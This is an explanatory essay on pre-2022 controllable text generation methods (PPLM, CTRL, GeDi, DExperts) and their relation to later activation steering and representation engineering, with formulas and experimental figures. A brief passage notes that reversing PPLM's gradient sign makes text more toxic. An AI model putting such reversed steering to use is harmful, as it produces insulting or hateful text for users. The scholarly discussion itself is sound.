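# How controllable text generation before 2022 anticipated representation engineering

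## Background: two attempts to control what a language model writes

Controllable text generation means making a language model produce text with a chosen attribute, such as a topic, a positive or negative sentiment, or the absence of toxic language. Researchers in natural language processing built many of its best-known methods between 2019 and 2021. Representation engineering is a later research programme, which an AI safety group named in October 2023. Its practitioners look for the internal pattern that represents a concept such as honesty in a neural network, then change that pattern to change the network's behaviour. Some of the older methods also changed a network's internal state while it ran. How far they anticipated representation engineering depends on details of how language models work and on what "anticipated" means.

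### From text to the next token

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, used a vocabulary of roughly 250,000 tokens, about four times the size common at the time. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

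$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

To generate text, a program picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Nearly all the models that matter here are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In the smallest version of GPT-2, the OpenAI model on which most of the early experiments ran, the list has 768 entries; in the largest, GPT-2-XL, it has 1,600. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 12 in the small model and 48 in the large one. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe this passage as a residual stream: a running vector for each token, which every layer reads from and adds to. The description has lasted. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*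 (2026) gives the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1}+\Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}}+\Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens. For each token, it computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens up to that point, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to add up the values. Programs usually store past keys and values to avoid recomputing them. Changing the stored keys and values affects everything the model generates afterwards, because later tokens get information about earlier ones only through them. The feed-forward block processes each position separately.

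The intermediate numbers the network computes are its activations, or hidden states. Ferrando and colleagues use "activations" and "representations" interchangeably, so the names of two research programmes, "activation engineering" and "representation engineering", don't necessarily refer to different objects in the network.

After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix $W_U$ converts the final vector into logits, one score $z_i$ for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

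$$p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ sets how random the choice of token is. Keskar and colleagues give the example of a prompt asking for the capital of Australia. A well-trained model puts most of the probability on Canberra but some on Melbourne and Sydney, so a random draw will sometimes produce a wrong answer. As $T$ approaches zero, the program always takes the top-scoring token.

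A forward pass is one run of the network from input to logits. A backward pass computes the gradient, which gives how a small change in each number inside the network would change a final score. Training uses gradients to adjust the network's weights, which are its permanent parameters. Gradients can also be used to adjust the activations while the weights stay frozen, and much of the early work relied on this.

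Because each layer only adds to the stream, a vector $v$ inserted at one layer stays in the sum. Ignoring a rescaling step before the readout, it contributes $W_U v$ directly to the logits. It also changes the input to every later layer, with effects that are hard to predict. If $v$ is inserted after the last layer, only the direct contribution remains, and the intervention adds a fixed bonus or penalty to each token's score.

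### Four places to intervene

A researcher can change what a model writes by changing its weights, prompt, activations or logits. Training changes the weights. CTRL, for example, was trained on texts that each began with a label for their source or style. The prompt is the text that comes before the model's own, and researchers have tuned it by hand and by machine, sometimes replacing its words with optimised vectors. A researcher can also change the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights or the prompt. Finally, a program can raise or lower the logits, which are the scores of candidate tokens, without changing anything inside the network. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare et al., 2020) did this with the help of a smaller model.

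The boundaries between these approaches blur in practice, which has caused some confusion about who did what. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, which uses gradients from a small classifier to shift the hidden activations of a frozen GPT-2. The survey *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) puts PPLM under "decoding-time intervention", beside GeDi, but puts activation addition, a 2023 steering method, under "latent space manipulation". *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the latter method, classifies PPLM inconsistently. Its 2024 revision cites PPLM once in a list of work that intervenes on weights and once in a table column for activations. The table is right, since PPLM leaves the weights untouched. A reader who relied on the survey's categories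 could easily miss that PPLM and activation addition both modify hidden activations.

### Who pursued control, and why

A plain language model learns the distribution $p(x)$ of ordinary text. Controllable text generation aims for $p(x\mid a)$, the distribution of text given an attribute $a$. *A Survey of Controllable Text Generation using Transformer-based Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2022) lists sentiment, topic, keywords, a speaker's persona, the order of events in a story and the form of a poem among the possible attributes. The comparison with representation engineering mostly concerns the looser, semantic attributes, such as sentiment and topic. The text must also still be good text. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with a reply to a gardener that is on topic but useless: "Tomatoes need sun water good grow."

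This work came from company laboratories and universities. Salesforce developed CTRL and GeDi, and Uber AI developed PPLM with co-authors at Caltech and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Papers in the field appeared in general natural language processing venues; Zhang and colleagues report looking for influential ones at the conferences ACL, EMNLP and NAACL and in the journal TACL. Much of the motivation was commercial. Madotto (2021), a PPLM co-author, argued in the doctoral thesis *Taming the Beast* that controlling dialogue systems met "an industrial need". Assistants such as Alexa and Siri were moving from hand-written rules towards neural networks, and the lack of explicit control over their replies was a main obstacle to wide deployment.

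The earlier researchers were interested in safety as well as style, though by safety they meant avoiding text that would insult users. Krause and colleagues wanted to make large models "safer and more controllable" because the web text used in training contains so much toxicity and hate.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), from the Center for AI Safety, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and several other institutions, had a different kind of safety in mind. *Representation Engineering* presents their programme as a route to transparency, meaning an understanding of what goes on inside a model, and applies it to lying and power-seeking, among other things. The programme has two halves. Representation reading locates a concept in the activations, and representation control changes the activations to alter behaviour. The paper contrasts this approach with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain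 a network neuron by neuron and circuit by circuit. PPLM has no real counterpart to representation reading. Its classifier serves to steer the text, and the PPLM paper does not present it as a way to find out whether a model is lying.

Turner and colleagues came from a similar background. Their affiliations include DeepMind, Anthropic and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing AI-risk organisation, and their work grew out of what Zou and colleagues call "a series of blog posts". vgel.me's tutorial *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip* jokingly calls the October 2023 authors "Responsible AI Safety and INterpretability researchers", or RAISINs. The two communities had different employers and publishing habits, which matters when asking who read whose work.

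The 2025 survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues) defines representation engineering broadly, as any technique that manipulates a model's representations to control its behaviour with regard to a concept. It treats "activation engineering" as another name for the field, but uses "representation engineering" because some methods write the change into the weights. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) stresses the use of contrasting inputs, such as honest and dishonest statements, to find the concept. PPLM looks like representation engineering four years early under the broad definition. It fits the narrower one less well because its topic control needs only a list of words, although its sentiment classifier does learn from labelled examples.

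The surveys also show that the fields now overlap. Liang and colleagues count activation addition as a form of controllable text generation, and Wehner and colleagues list controlled text generation as one application of representation engineering.

### A timeline, 2019 to 2023

- July 2019: Subramani, Bowman and Cho (2019), in *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?*, add an optimised vector to the hidden states of a frozen recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, and recover a chosen sentence.
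- September 2019: Keskar and colleagues release CTRL, which takes control codes as part of its input.
- December 2019: Dathathri and colleagues release PPLM, which steers hidden activations with gradients.
- August 2020: Subramani and Suresh (2020), in *Discovering Useful Sentence Representations from Large Pretrained Language Models*, carry sentence recovery over to a frozen GPT-2.
- September 2020: Krause and colleagues release GeDi, which reweights the probabilities of candidate tokens.
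- 2021: Alisa Liu and colleagues release DExperts, which adjusts logits with the help of models trained on wanted and unwanted text.
- May 2022: Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, coin the term "steering vector".
- May 2023: Turner and co-workers post activation addition online, with a preprint in August; they compute a steering vector by subtracting the activations of one prompt from those of another.
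- June 2023: Kenneth Li and colleagues release inference-time intervention, which shifts selected attention heads towards truthful answers.
- October 2023: Zou and colleagues name representation engineering.

The May 2022 paper falls just after the cut-off for work "before 2022", but its method of adding an optimised vector counts as earlier work. An August 2020 preprint by two of its three authors already adds a single vector, found by gradient descent, to the layers of a frozen GPT-2. The later paper keeps the optimisation target and draws its test sentences from the same four sources: film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia. Its sentiment-transfer experiment does not appear in the preprint, so using the vector to change a sentence's sentiment strictly belongs to 2022.

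### What "anticipated" can mean

CTRL anticipated activation addition's goal of letting a user ask for text on a given topic. The two methods have almost nothing else in common, so the shared goal is weak grounds for saying that activation addition repeats CTRL.

Subramani and Suresh, in their 2020 preprint, and Turner and colleagues both added a vector to the hidden states of a frozen transformer, but they obtained the vector differently. Subramani and Suresh searched for it by optimisation, one sentence at a time, while Turner and colleagues computed it with two forward passes and a subtraction. The two methods therefore share an operation only if the operation is defined as adding the vector and excludes how the vector is obtained.

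Two works can also share a finding, meaning a fact about how models behave. An example would be that adding a fixed vector to the middle layers changes sentiment and leaves the text fluent. Different methods can establish the same finding. Applying an old method to a larger model or an untried concept can also reveal a new one.

Earlier work can also anticipate later work by descent, meaning that the later authors read it and built on it. Some links of this kind are easy to find. Dathathri and colleagues cited the 2019 sentence-recovery paper, though as "interesting but tangential". In 2022, Subramani and colleagues cited PPLM among the successes that led them to manipulate hidden states. In the 2024 revision of their 2023 paper, Turner and colleagues credit the 2022 paper with helping to pioneer activation engineering and call PPLM "an early antecedent". These citations form a chain from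 2019 to the 2024 revision, but a citation in a revision doesn't show what the authors had read when they did the work.

### Rediscovery and the evidence for it

A paper rediscovers an idea or result if it presents it as new without citing an earlier public version that is close enough to count as the same. If the later authors cite the earlier work and say what they took from it, the earlier work anticipated theirs, but they did not rediscover it. The part claimed as new must also be the part that was already public. Turner and colleagues claim that their vectors come from forward passes alone, with no optimisation and no labelled data beyond the prompts. They do not claim to be the first to steer a model through its activations. Showing that activation addition was a rediscovery would therefore require finding an earlier public method that produced vectors in this way, or showing that the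 difference from earlier methods is too small to matter.

There is no exact threshold for how similar a later method must be to an earlier one to count as a rediscovery. A workable test is whether someone who had read the earlier paper could have written down the later method without a further idea. Good evidence of rediscovery would be a dated earlier paper that passes this test and a later paper that claims novelty but doesn't cite the earlier one in its first version. The case would be stronger if the later authors said they hadn't known of the earlier work.

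Four kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Mathematics can show whether two operations are identical, or whether one is a special case of the other, but not whether anyone noticed. Experiments can show whether the methods produce the same effects, and whether the later ones work better or work on attributes the earlier ones never addressed. However, testing a 2019 method on a small GPT-2 against a 2023 method on a much larger model is a poor comparison.

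Citations are the most direct evidence of whether a paper acknowledged earlier work, especially when successive versions of the paper survive. They are less reliable evidence of influence, because people cite papers they have barely read and absorb ideas from colleagues without seeing the source. Researchers' own accounts can help show influence, since only they know what they had read and why they thought their work was new. But they often gave these accounts after someone had pointed out the earlier work, so early remarks deserve more weight than late ones.

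## Plug and Play Language Models: steering hidden activations with gradients, 2019

PPLM changes a language model's activations as it generates text and leaves its weights alone, so it is a natural place to look for an early form of representation engineering. Dathathri and colleagues wanted a practical alternative to training. In 2019, giving a model a new attribute meant fine-tuning an existing model or training one from scratch, as Keskar and colleagues did with the 1.6-billion-parameter CTRL. PPLM instead pairs an unmodified GPT-2 with an attribute model, a small classifier or word list that scores how strongly a text shows the desired attribute. Users can unplug one attribute model and plug in another, hence the name.

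### An idea from image generation

The name and much of the mathematics came from work on pictures. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, wanted to generate images of a chosen class without training a generator for each class. They started from Bayes' rule, written here with $x$ for the image and $a$ for the class:

$$p(x\mid a)=\frac{p(a\mid x)\,p(x)}{p(a)}\propto p(a\mid x)\,p(x)$$

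An ordinary image classifier supplies $p(a\mid x)$, the probability that image $x$ belongs to class $a$. The other factor, $p(x)$, measures how plausible $x$ is as an image, whatever its class. The denominator doesn't depend on $x$, so a search for good images can ignore it.

The search starts somewhere arbitrary and moves in small steps:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\epsilon_1\nabla\log p(x_t)+\epsilon_2\nabla\log p(a\mid x_t)+\text{noise}$$

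The $\epsilon_1$ term pulls the search towards images that look real, the $\epsilon_2$ term pulls it towards images that the classifier assigns to the class, and the noise keeps the results varied. If $\epsilon_1$ is zero, the search tends to end in patterns that mean nothing to a person but that the classifier labels with great confidence, which Nguyen and colleagues call "fooling" examples. PPLM can likewise produce text that its classifier scores highly but that means nothing to a reader.

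In the best versions of their method, Nguyen and colleagues took these steps in a hidden code, which a generator network then turned into an image. They could also swap in a classifier trained on photographs of places, and a generator that had learned from a different set of images then produced passable alleys and hotel rooms. They expected the approach to work for many other kinds of data. Jason Yosinski of Uber AI co-wrote this paper and was a senior author of PPLM, whose contribution statement credits him with "posing the model mathematically".

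Text presents two difficulties that images don't. Words are discrete, so a program can't make a word slightly more positive. GPT-2 also writes one token at a time, so no single code represents the whole passage. Dathathri and colleagues dealt with both difficulties by adjusting the continuous activations inside the model anew for each token.

### One token, step by step

The activations in question are the stored keys and values through which a transformer reads earlier tokens. Dathathri and colleagues collect them, for all layers and all tokens so far, into a history $H_t$. One step of the model takes the latest token and the history, and returns a final vector $o_{t+1}$ and a longer history:

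$$o_{t+1},\,H_{t+1}=\mathrm{LM}(x_t,H_t)$$

They change $H_t$ and nothing else, and describe the result as "gradual reinterpretations of the past".

To write the next token, the program first runs GPT-2 forward to get the attribute model's score, then backward to get the gradient. Let $\Delta H_t$ be the change to the history, which starts at zero, and let $g$ be the gradient of $\log p(a\mid H_t+\Delta H_t)$ with respect to $\Delta H_t$. The update is

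$$\Delta H_t\leftarrow\Delta H_t+\alpha\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert^{\gamma}}$$

The user controls the steering through the step size $\alpha$. The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much the size of the gradient matters. In the sentiment experiments $\gamma$ was 1, so each step had length $\alpha$ regardless of the gradient's size. The program computes a separate $\lVert g\rVert$ for each layer, so no layer's update dominates the others. It repeats the update three times in the topic experiments, with $\alpha=0.01$, and ten times in the sentiment experiments, with $\alpha=0.03$. One more forward pass with the altered history $\tilde H_t=H_t+\Delta H_t$ gives a new distribution $\tilde p_{t+1}$ over the next token. The altered history also carries over to the following token, so the text moves towards the attribute gradually.

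A steering vector that stays the same for a whole text needs no further computation once someone has found it. PPLM needs more because $\Delta H_t$ depends on the text so far, so each new token makes the old gradient out of date. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) puts a backward pass at about twice the work of a forward pass and PPLM at four times the base model's computation per token. That figure is for a single update. With $m$ updates, the same reasoning gives $3m+1$ times the base model's work, or 31 times when $m$ is ten.

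### Word lists and one-layer classifiers

For topics, the attribute model is a bag of words, an unordered list such as "planet", "galaxy", "orbit" and fifteen others for space. The score is the log of the total probability that GPT-2 gives to the $k$ words $w_i$ on the list as the next token:

$$\log p(a\mid x)=\log\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_{t+1}[w_i]$$

Nobody has to train anything. Dathathri and colleagues took their lists for seven topics from a website of vocabulary lists for teachers.

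The method produced related words as well as words from the list. In one science sample, GPT-2 wrote "question" and "philosophers" before it reached "laws", the first word that was on the list. The program had changed the activations to make "laws" more likely, and this made related words more likely too. Dathathri and colleagues remarked on this effect, which is the closest the paper comes to a finding about how GPT-2 represents topics.

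Sentiment is harder to capture in a word list, so Plug and Play Language Models uses a trained classifier for it. The classifier is a single linear layer that reads the average of GPT-2's final-layer vectors over the text. It has about a thousand parameters per attribute, compared with 345 million in the GPT-2 model. It was trained on labelled film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, but it steered texts about potatoes, lakes and presidents.

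The classifier needs a token to score, but gradients cannot pass through a randomly sampled token. The program instead feeds GPT-2 a blend of all the tokens, weighted by their probabilities, runs it one step further, and applies the classifier to the result. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that this gives a biased estimate. The method also looks only one token ahead, a greediness that Yang and Klein (2021) pointed out in *FUDGE*. Their own predictor estimates whether the finished text will have the attribute.

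Both attribute models are crude by the standards of representation engineering, but the sentiment classifier, like a probe, is a linear layer trained on activations. Dathathri and colleagues used it only to compute gradients.

### Keeping the text readable

On its own, the update makes GPT-2 generate the textual equivalent of fooling examples. PPLM has two safeguards against this, which together take the place of the factor $p(x)$.

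One is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the altered next-token distribution has moved from the original. The program combines this penalty, with a weight of 0.01, with the attribute score before it takes the gradient. The other safeguard works on the output. The program samples the token from a geometric mean of the altered and original distributions:

$$x_{t+1}\sim\frac{1}{\beta}\,\tilde p_{t+1}^{\,\gamma_{gm}}\,p_{t+1}^{\,1-\gamma_{gm}}$$

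Here $\beta$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and $\gamma_{gm}$ lies between 0.8 and 0.95. A token to which unmodified GPT-2 assigns a very low probability stays unlikely however highly the attribute model scores it. The formula is equivalent to taking a weighted average of the altered and original logits, so PPLM intervenes on the logits as well as on the activations.

PPLM can also generate several steered texts and keep the best. In the main experiments it generated ten at a time, discarded the repetitive ones and ranked the rest by the attribute model's score. Ranking requires no access to activations, and it accounts for much of PPLM's success.

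### What the activations contributed

Dathathri and colleagues compared four versions of the 345-million-parameter GPT-2: the unchanged model, one with ranking only, one with changed activations only, and one with both. For topics, each version generated 420 passages, spread over seven topics and twenty neutral openings such as "The issue focused" and "In summary". For sentiment, each generated 45 positive and 45 negative passages from fifteen openings. Nine paid annotators saw the passages in pairs without knowing their origin, and chose which had the intended topic or sentiment, or answered "both" or "neither". Three annotators judged each pair, and the majority decided. The annotators also rated fluency from 1 to 5.

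| Version | On topic | Fluency, topic | Right sentiment | Fluency, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Ranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Changed activations only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Both | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

Changing GPT-2's activations raised the share of on-topic passages by 35.8 percentage points, with a small loss of fluency. Ranking several samples and keeping the best raised it by 4.7. If GPT-2 almost never writes about the military after "In summary", ranking ten of its attempts won't help much.

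For sentiment, however, ranking alone did slightly better than changing activations alone, without reducing fluency as the latter did. Changing GPT-2's activations raised the share of positive passages from 3.7% to 41.5%, but the share of negative passages only from 34.8% to 37.8%. For clickbait, a third style that appears only in the supplement, changing activations lowered the share from 36.3% to 33.3%, while ranking raised it to 60.7%.

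Altering the activations seems to help most when the base model rarely produces the attribute unprompted. It also gives ranking better samples to choose from, since ranking added 34.1 points to the altered model's sentiment score and 22.2 to the unaltered one's. The 73.7% score comes from choosing the best of ten samples, so it doesn't show what activation steering alone could do in 2019.

### Comparisons with other methods

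PPLM's main rival was CTRL, which had suitable labels for five of the seven topics. On those five, annotators judged 56.0% of PPLM's passages to be on topic, against 50.0% of CTRL's. CTRL did better on sentiment, with 76.7% against 70.0%. The gap was wider when an external classifier trained on film reviews scored the passages, with CTRL at 96.6% and PPLM at 78.8% in the ablation. PPLM did very well for a method with about a thousand trained parameters.

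Annotators judged 84.4% of PPLM's passages positive, against only 13.3% for a GPT-2 that OpenAI researchers had fine-tuned with reinforcement learning to write text people judged positive. There are good reasons to be cautious about these figures. The supplement gives 26.7% for the fine-tuned model, and the external classifier labelled 77.8% of its passages positive. Because the evaluation was pairwise, each percentage also depends on the method used for comparison. PPLM's sentiment score was only 70.0% against CTRL and 61.1% against weighted decoding.

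Weighted decoding multiplies the output probabilities and leaves the activations unchanged. For topics, Dathathri and colleagues made every listed word eleven times as likely. Weighted decoding scored 35.7% on topic, against 47.8% for PPLM, and 18.9% on sentiment, no better than unchanged GPT-2. They concluded that "shifting meaning in latent space is more effective than shifting the output distribution". They argued that reweighting can promote only the listed words, whereas changing the activations also promotes related words.

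Of the paper's claims, this one comes closest to the later case for activation engineering, but the evidence for it is thin. Dathathri and colleagues call their version of weighted decoding a weak baseline and report it at only one strength. Even so, it beat the full PPLM on two topics, legal (63.3% against 40.6%) and military (33.3% against 27.2%). Later work by Yang and Klein also weakened the explanation. Their system changed only output probabilities, yet it wrote of a "mysterious ship" when steered towards space, though "ship" was not on the list. Their predictor had learned that such a phrase leads naturally to words that were. The 2019 experiment shows that changing activations beat a simple way of changing outputs.

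### Toxic text, and the same method in reverse

To make GPT-2 less toxic, Dathathri and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier on comments labelled for toxicity and used its gradient to lower the toxicity score. They tested this on adversarial triggers, near-nonsense strings that a search procedure had optimised to make GPT-2 produce racist text. Four volunteers labelled the results, and toxic passages fell from 318 of 500 to 23 of 500.

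This experiment used one sample each time, with no ranking, so the drop is better evidence for the effect of the activation change than the sentiment figures are. However, the search had tuned the triggers to unmodified GPT-2, and almost any disturbance to the activations might have made them less effective. A random change of the same size would have been a useful control, but the paper compares only the model before and after PPLM.

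The effect was much weaker with ordinary prompts. Dathathri and colleagues used the names of three ethnic or religious groups as prompts and generated fifty samples for each. Toxicity fell from 10% to 6% for one group and from 12% to 4% for another, but rose from 8% to 10% for the third. None of these changes was statistically significant.

A user can make text more toxic by reversing the sign of the gradient. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledged that "nearly the same mechanism could be exploited" for this purpose, but judged that the work would do more good than harm. Any method that finds a direction for an attribute and lets the user choose the sign can be misused in the same way, including the steering vectors of 2023.

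### Limits in the original paper

A series of samples about potatoes shows the effect of raising the steering strength $\alpha$. With the science word list and $\alpha=0.0001$, GPT-2 wrote an ordinary botanical description. At 0.01 it mentioned researchers and a study. At 0.05 it began sensibly but then repeated the word "experiment", and at 0.1 its output was almost entirely that word.

Dathathri and colleagues had several remedies for repetition. They could stop changing the activations after the first twenty tokens, which kept the text on topic and mostly stopped the repetition. With word lists, they changed only the keys and values of the last five tokens. They also divided each gradient by the size of the largest so far, instead of by its own size, so that the activations changed strongly only where a listed word was fairly likely to fit. This was meant to get a listed word into the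 passage once rather than at every position. All these settings had to be tuned by hand, and an odd pairing of opening and topic, such as a pizza and religion, needed two or three times the usual strength.

The paper also describes religion, science and politics as easier topics, and computers and space as harder ones, but its detailed figures only partly support this. With ranking and changed activations together, computers reached 64.4%, second only to politics, and the military came last at 27.2%. The figures for changed activations alone put computers and space last, at 5.8% and 4.7%. But those two values give the seven topics an average of about 34%, not the 46.9% that the paper reports. Misplaced decimal points would explain the gap, because 58% and 47% would bring the average to about 47%. If so, the hard topics were the military and law.

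### Later criticism: speed

The company Hugging Face helped add PPLM to the code of its widely used language model library soon after the release. Other groups could then run the method easily, and they complained almost immediately that it was slow.

Krause and colleagues timed PPLM on GPT-2-XL with ten updates per token. It took 3.116 seconds per token, about fifty times as long as the unmodified model's 0.060. GeDi, their own method, took 0.095. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which introduced a large test of toxic continuations, reports 14 seconds per passage for PPLM and 0.2 for plain GPT-2. The paper used fewer samples for PPLM because it was "extremely computationally intensive". *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* (2022) reports that PPLM took about 80 minutes to generate fifty samples, one at a time and with thirty updates per token. *Leashing the Inner Demons* (2022)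 found a smaller slowdown, with PPLM 7.7 times slower than GPT-2. Differences in the number of updates probably explain much of the variation.

Two of PPLM's creators, Madotto and Dathathri, agreed with the critics. In *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (Madotto, Ishii and colleagues, 2020), they applied PPLM to DialoGPT, a relative of GPT-2 trained on Reddit conversations. They called the result unsuitable for interactive use and reported 148.5 seconds per token. That is nearly fifty times the figure Krause and colleagues reported, even though the model was smaller, so the two teams almost certainly timed different things. But even the lower figure, about three seconds per token, is too slow for a chatbot.

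They ran PPLM in advance to write a set of dialogues in the wanted style, then trained adapters, small modules inserted after each layer, to imitate those dialogues. The adapters added less than 1.5% to the model's parameters for each style, and the model took 0.123 seconds per token with them. The adapters also followed the wanted style more reliably than PPLM. They replaced its slow search for the right change to the activations with a fast, reusable component, though that component still had to be trained.

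### Later criticism: fluency and strength

The evidence on quality is more mixed. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) measured perplexity, which is low when another language model can predict a text well. On sentiment control, PPLM's perplexity was 142 for positive text and 182 for negative, compared with 29 for plain GPT-2. The steering also achieved little. After neutral prompts, 52.7% of continuations were positive when PPLM steered towards positivity, compared with 50.0% without it. The DExperts method, which changes only logits, reached 94.5% with a perplexity of 46. *Leashing the Inner Demons* also found that PPLM caused repetition.

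Human readers rated PPLM more favorably. In the tests that Krause and colleagues ran on openings from books, annotators gave positive PPLM text 4.14 out of 5 for resembling a book, compared with 4.18 for plain GPT-2-XL. Steering with PPLM raised the positivity rating from 3.18 to 3.53 or lowered it to 2.62. GeDi moved the rating further in both directions, though not by much on the positive side. Madotto and colleagues found no significant difference in how human the replies seemed between PPLM and the other systems they tested, but PPLM's replies lost their fluency once the step size and the number of updates were both high. Liu and colleagues may have run PPLM beyond the point where it works well, though even then, having so many settings to get right would be a weakness of the method.

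PPLM's effect on toxicity also depends on the prompts. When Liu and colleagues used harmless prompts, PPLM barely changed the chance of at least one toxic passage in 25, from 52.0% to 51.8%. *RealToxicityPrompts* lists PPLM among the most effective methods for toxic prompts. In the original paper, PPLM likewise had a large effect with adversarial triggers and almost none with ordinary openings.

PPLM can steer only towards attributes that its attribute model can detect in the activations. Yang and Klein tested it on writing the second line of a rhyming couplet in iambic pentameter, given first lines from Shakespeare's sonnets. PPLM succeeded in none of 154 cases, while their own method succeeded in 44%. They noticed that PPLM's classifiers for metre and rhyme were very poor, and suspected that GPT-2's last layer doesn't hold this information in a form that is easy to extract.

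Madaan, Bedathur and Saha (2022), in *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness*, used the same kind of search as PPLM, with about a hundred gradient steps, to rewrite sentences as test cases for other language software. Dathathri and colleagues had applied PPLM's change, $\Delta H_t$, to the keys and values in every layer. Madaan and colleagues instead describe it as a change to the last hidden layer, just before the model computes its logits, and they built their own system that way. A change at that point only shifts the next token's scores.

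## Control through training and through the output probabilities: CTRL, GeDi and their successors

GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts, three methods from 2020 and 2021, steered a language model by shifting the next token's scores, which required no access to the model's activations. They avoided PPLM's slow gradient steps and, in direct comparisons, usually steered text more strongly than PPLM did. GeDi grew out of CTRL, which put the control into the training data instead.

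### CTRL: labels in the training text

Keskar and colleagues placed a control code in front of each stretch of training text. Most codes name the source of the text, such as Wikipedia, Books, Horror or Reviews. The model then learns to predict each token with the code $c$ in view:

$$p(x\mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_{<i},c)$$

CTRL uses an ordinary transformer, though a large one for 2019. Training it on 140 gigabytes of text took about two weeks on 256 processor cores.

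A user steers the trained model by typing a code before the prompt. Given the prompt "A knife", CTRL wrote about a scream and a weeping spider with the Horror code, and about a satisfied customer who had bought knives for her husband with the Reviews code. Codes can also be combined. Reviews followed by a rating of 1.0 produced complaints about a flimsy phone case. The most flexible codes are web addresses, which Keskar and colleagues left at the start of each web page in the training data. They invented a CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister and changed only the year. CTRL wrote about Bush and Blair for 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018.

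A control code works only because the training texts that followed it had something in common. If no training texts were labelled as sarcastic, the model has no code for sarcasm, and adding one requires more training. Yang and Klein counted 55 codes, and *Topical Language Generation using Transformers* (2021) objects that such models are "restricted to the codes in the dataset". Users can extend the set a little by inventing web addresses or combining codes in unusual ways. For example, combining a dieting code with a translation prompt produced English and German sentences about losing weight.

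A code's effect also depends on the kind of text it was trained on. Liu and colleagues tested CTRL's five-star review code on openings from ordinary web pages, chosen so that plain GPT-2 continued them positively half the time. CTRL's continuations were positive only 61.8% of the time. Liu and colleagues concluded that training on Amazon reviews doesn't generalize to other kinds of text.

Keskar and colleagues also ran CTRL in reverse, to guess which part of the training data a sentence most resembled. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each code from the probability of the sentence under it:

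$$p(c\mid x)\propto p(x\mid c)\,p(c)$$

CTRL's top match for "Global warming is a lie." was a forum for unpopular opinions. Without the full stop, the top match was a forum for simple explanations. This is the closest CTRL comes to representation reading, but the calculation uses only output probabilities, and its result concerns the training data. The calculation matters more for what came next, because it turns a text generator into a classifier. GeDi, which Keskar co-wrote, uses such a classifier to steer another model.

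### GeDi: a small model guides a large one

GeDi is short for "generative discriminator". Krause and colleagues trained a small model with control codes, as in CTRL, and used it to guide a larger model that they left unchanged. They used GPT-2 medium to guide GPT-2-XL, which is more than four times as large.

At each position, the program runs the guide twice on the text so far, once with a code for the wanted attribute, $c$, and once with a code for its opposite, $\bar c$. For detoxification these are "non-toxic" and "toxic". Each run gives a probability for every possible next token. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the text belongs to the wanted class if it continues with a particular token $x_t$:

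$$P(c\mid x_{1:t})=\frac{P(c)\prod_{j=1}^{t}P(x_j\mid x_{<j},c)}{\sum_{c'\in\{c,\bar c\}}P(c')\prod_{j=1}^{t}P(x_j\mid x_{<j},c')}$$

If the two classes are equally likely initially and the guide assigns a text the same probability under both codes, each class has a probability of 0.5. Krause and colleagues also adjust the calculation for length, because small differences would otherwise add up over a long passage until every class probability was close to 0 or 1.

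The two codes make this fast. An ordinary classifier would have to reread the text with each candidate token appended, and GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. A language model scores all the candidates in one run, so GeDi needs two runs of the small model per position, one for each code, however large the vocabulary.

The program then multiplies the main model's probability for each token by the class probability, raised to a power $\omega$, and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

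$$P_\omega(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)\propto P_{\text{LM}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})\,P(c\mid x_{1:t})^{\omega}$$

Suppose the main model is choosing among three words to describe a film, and the wanted attribute is positive sentiment.

| Next token | Main model | Class probability | Result, $\omega=1$ | Result, $\omega=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| fine | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
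| awful | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

With $\omega=1$, the products are 0.18, 0.25 and 0.03, and dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives the fourth column. "Awful" is now very unlikely, but "fine" is still the most likely word. With $\omega=2$, "great" becomes the most likely.

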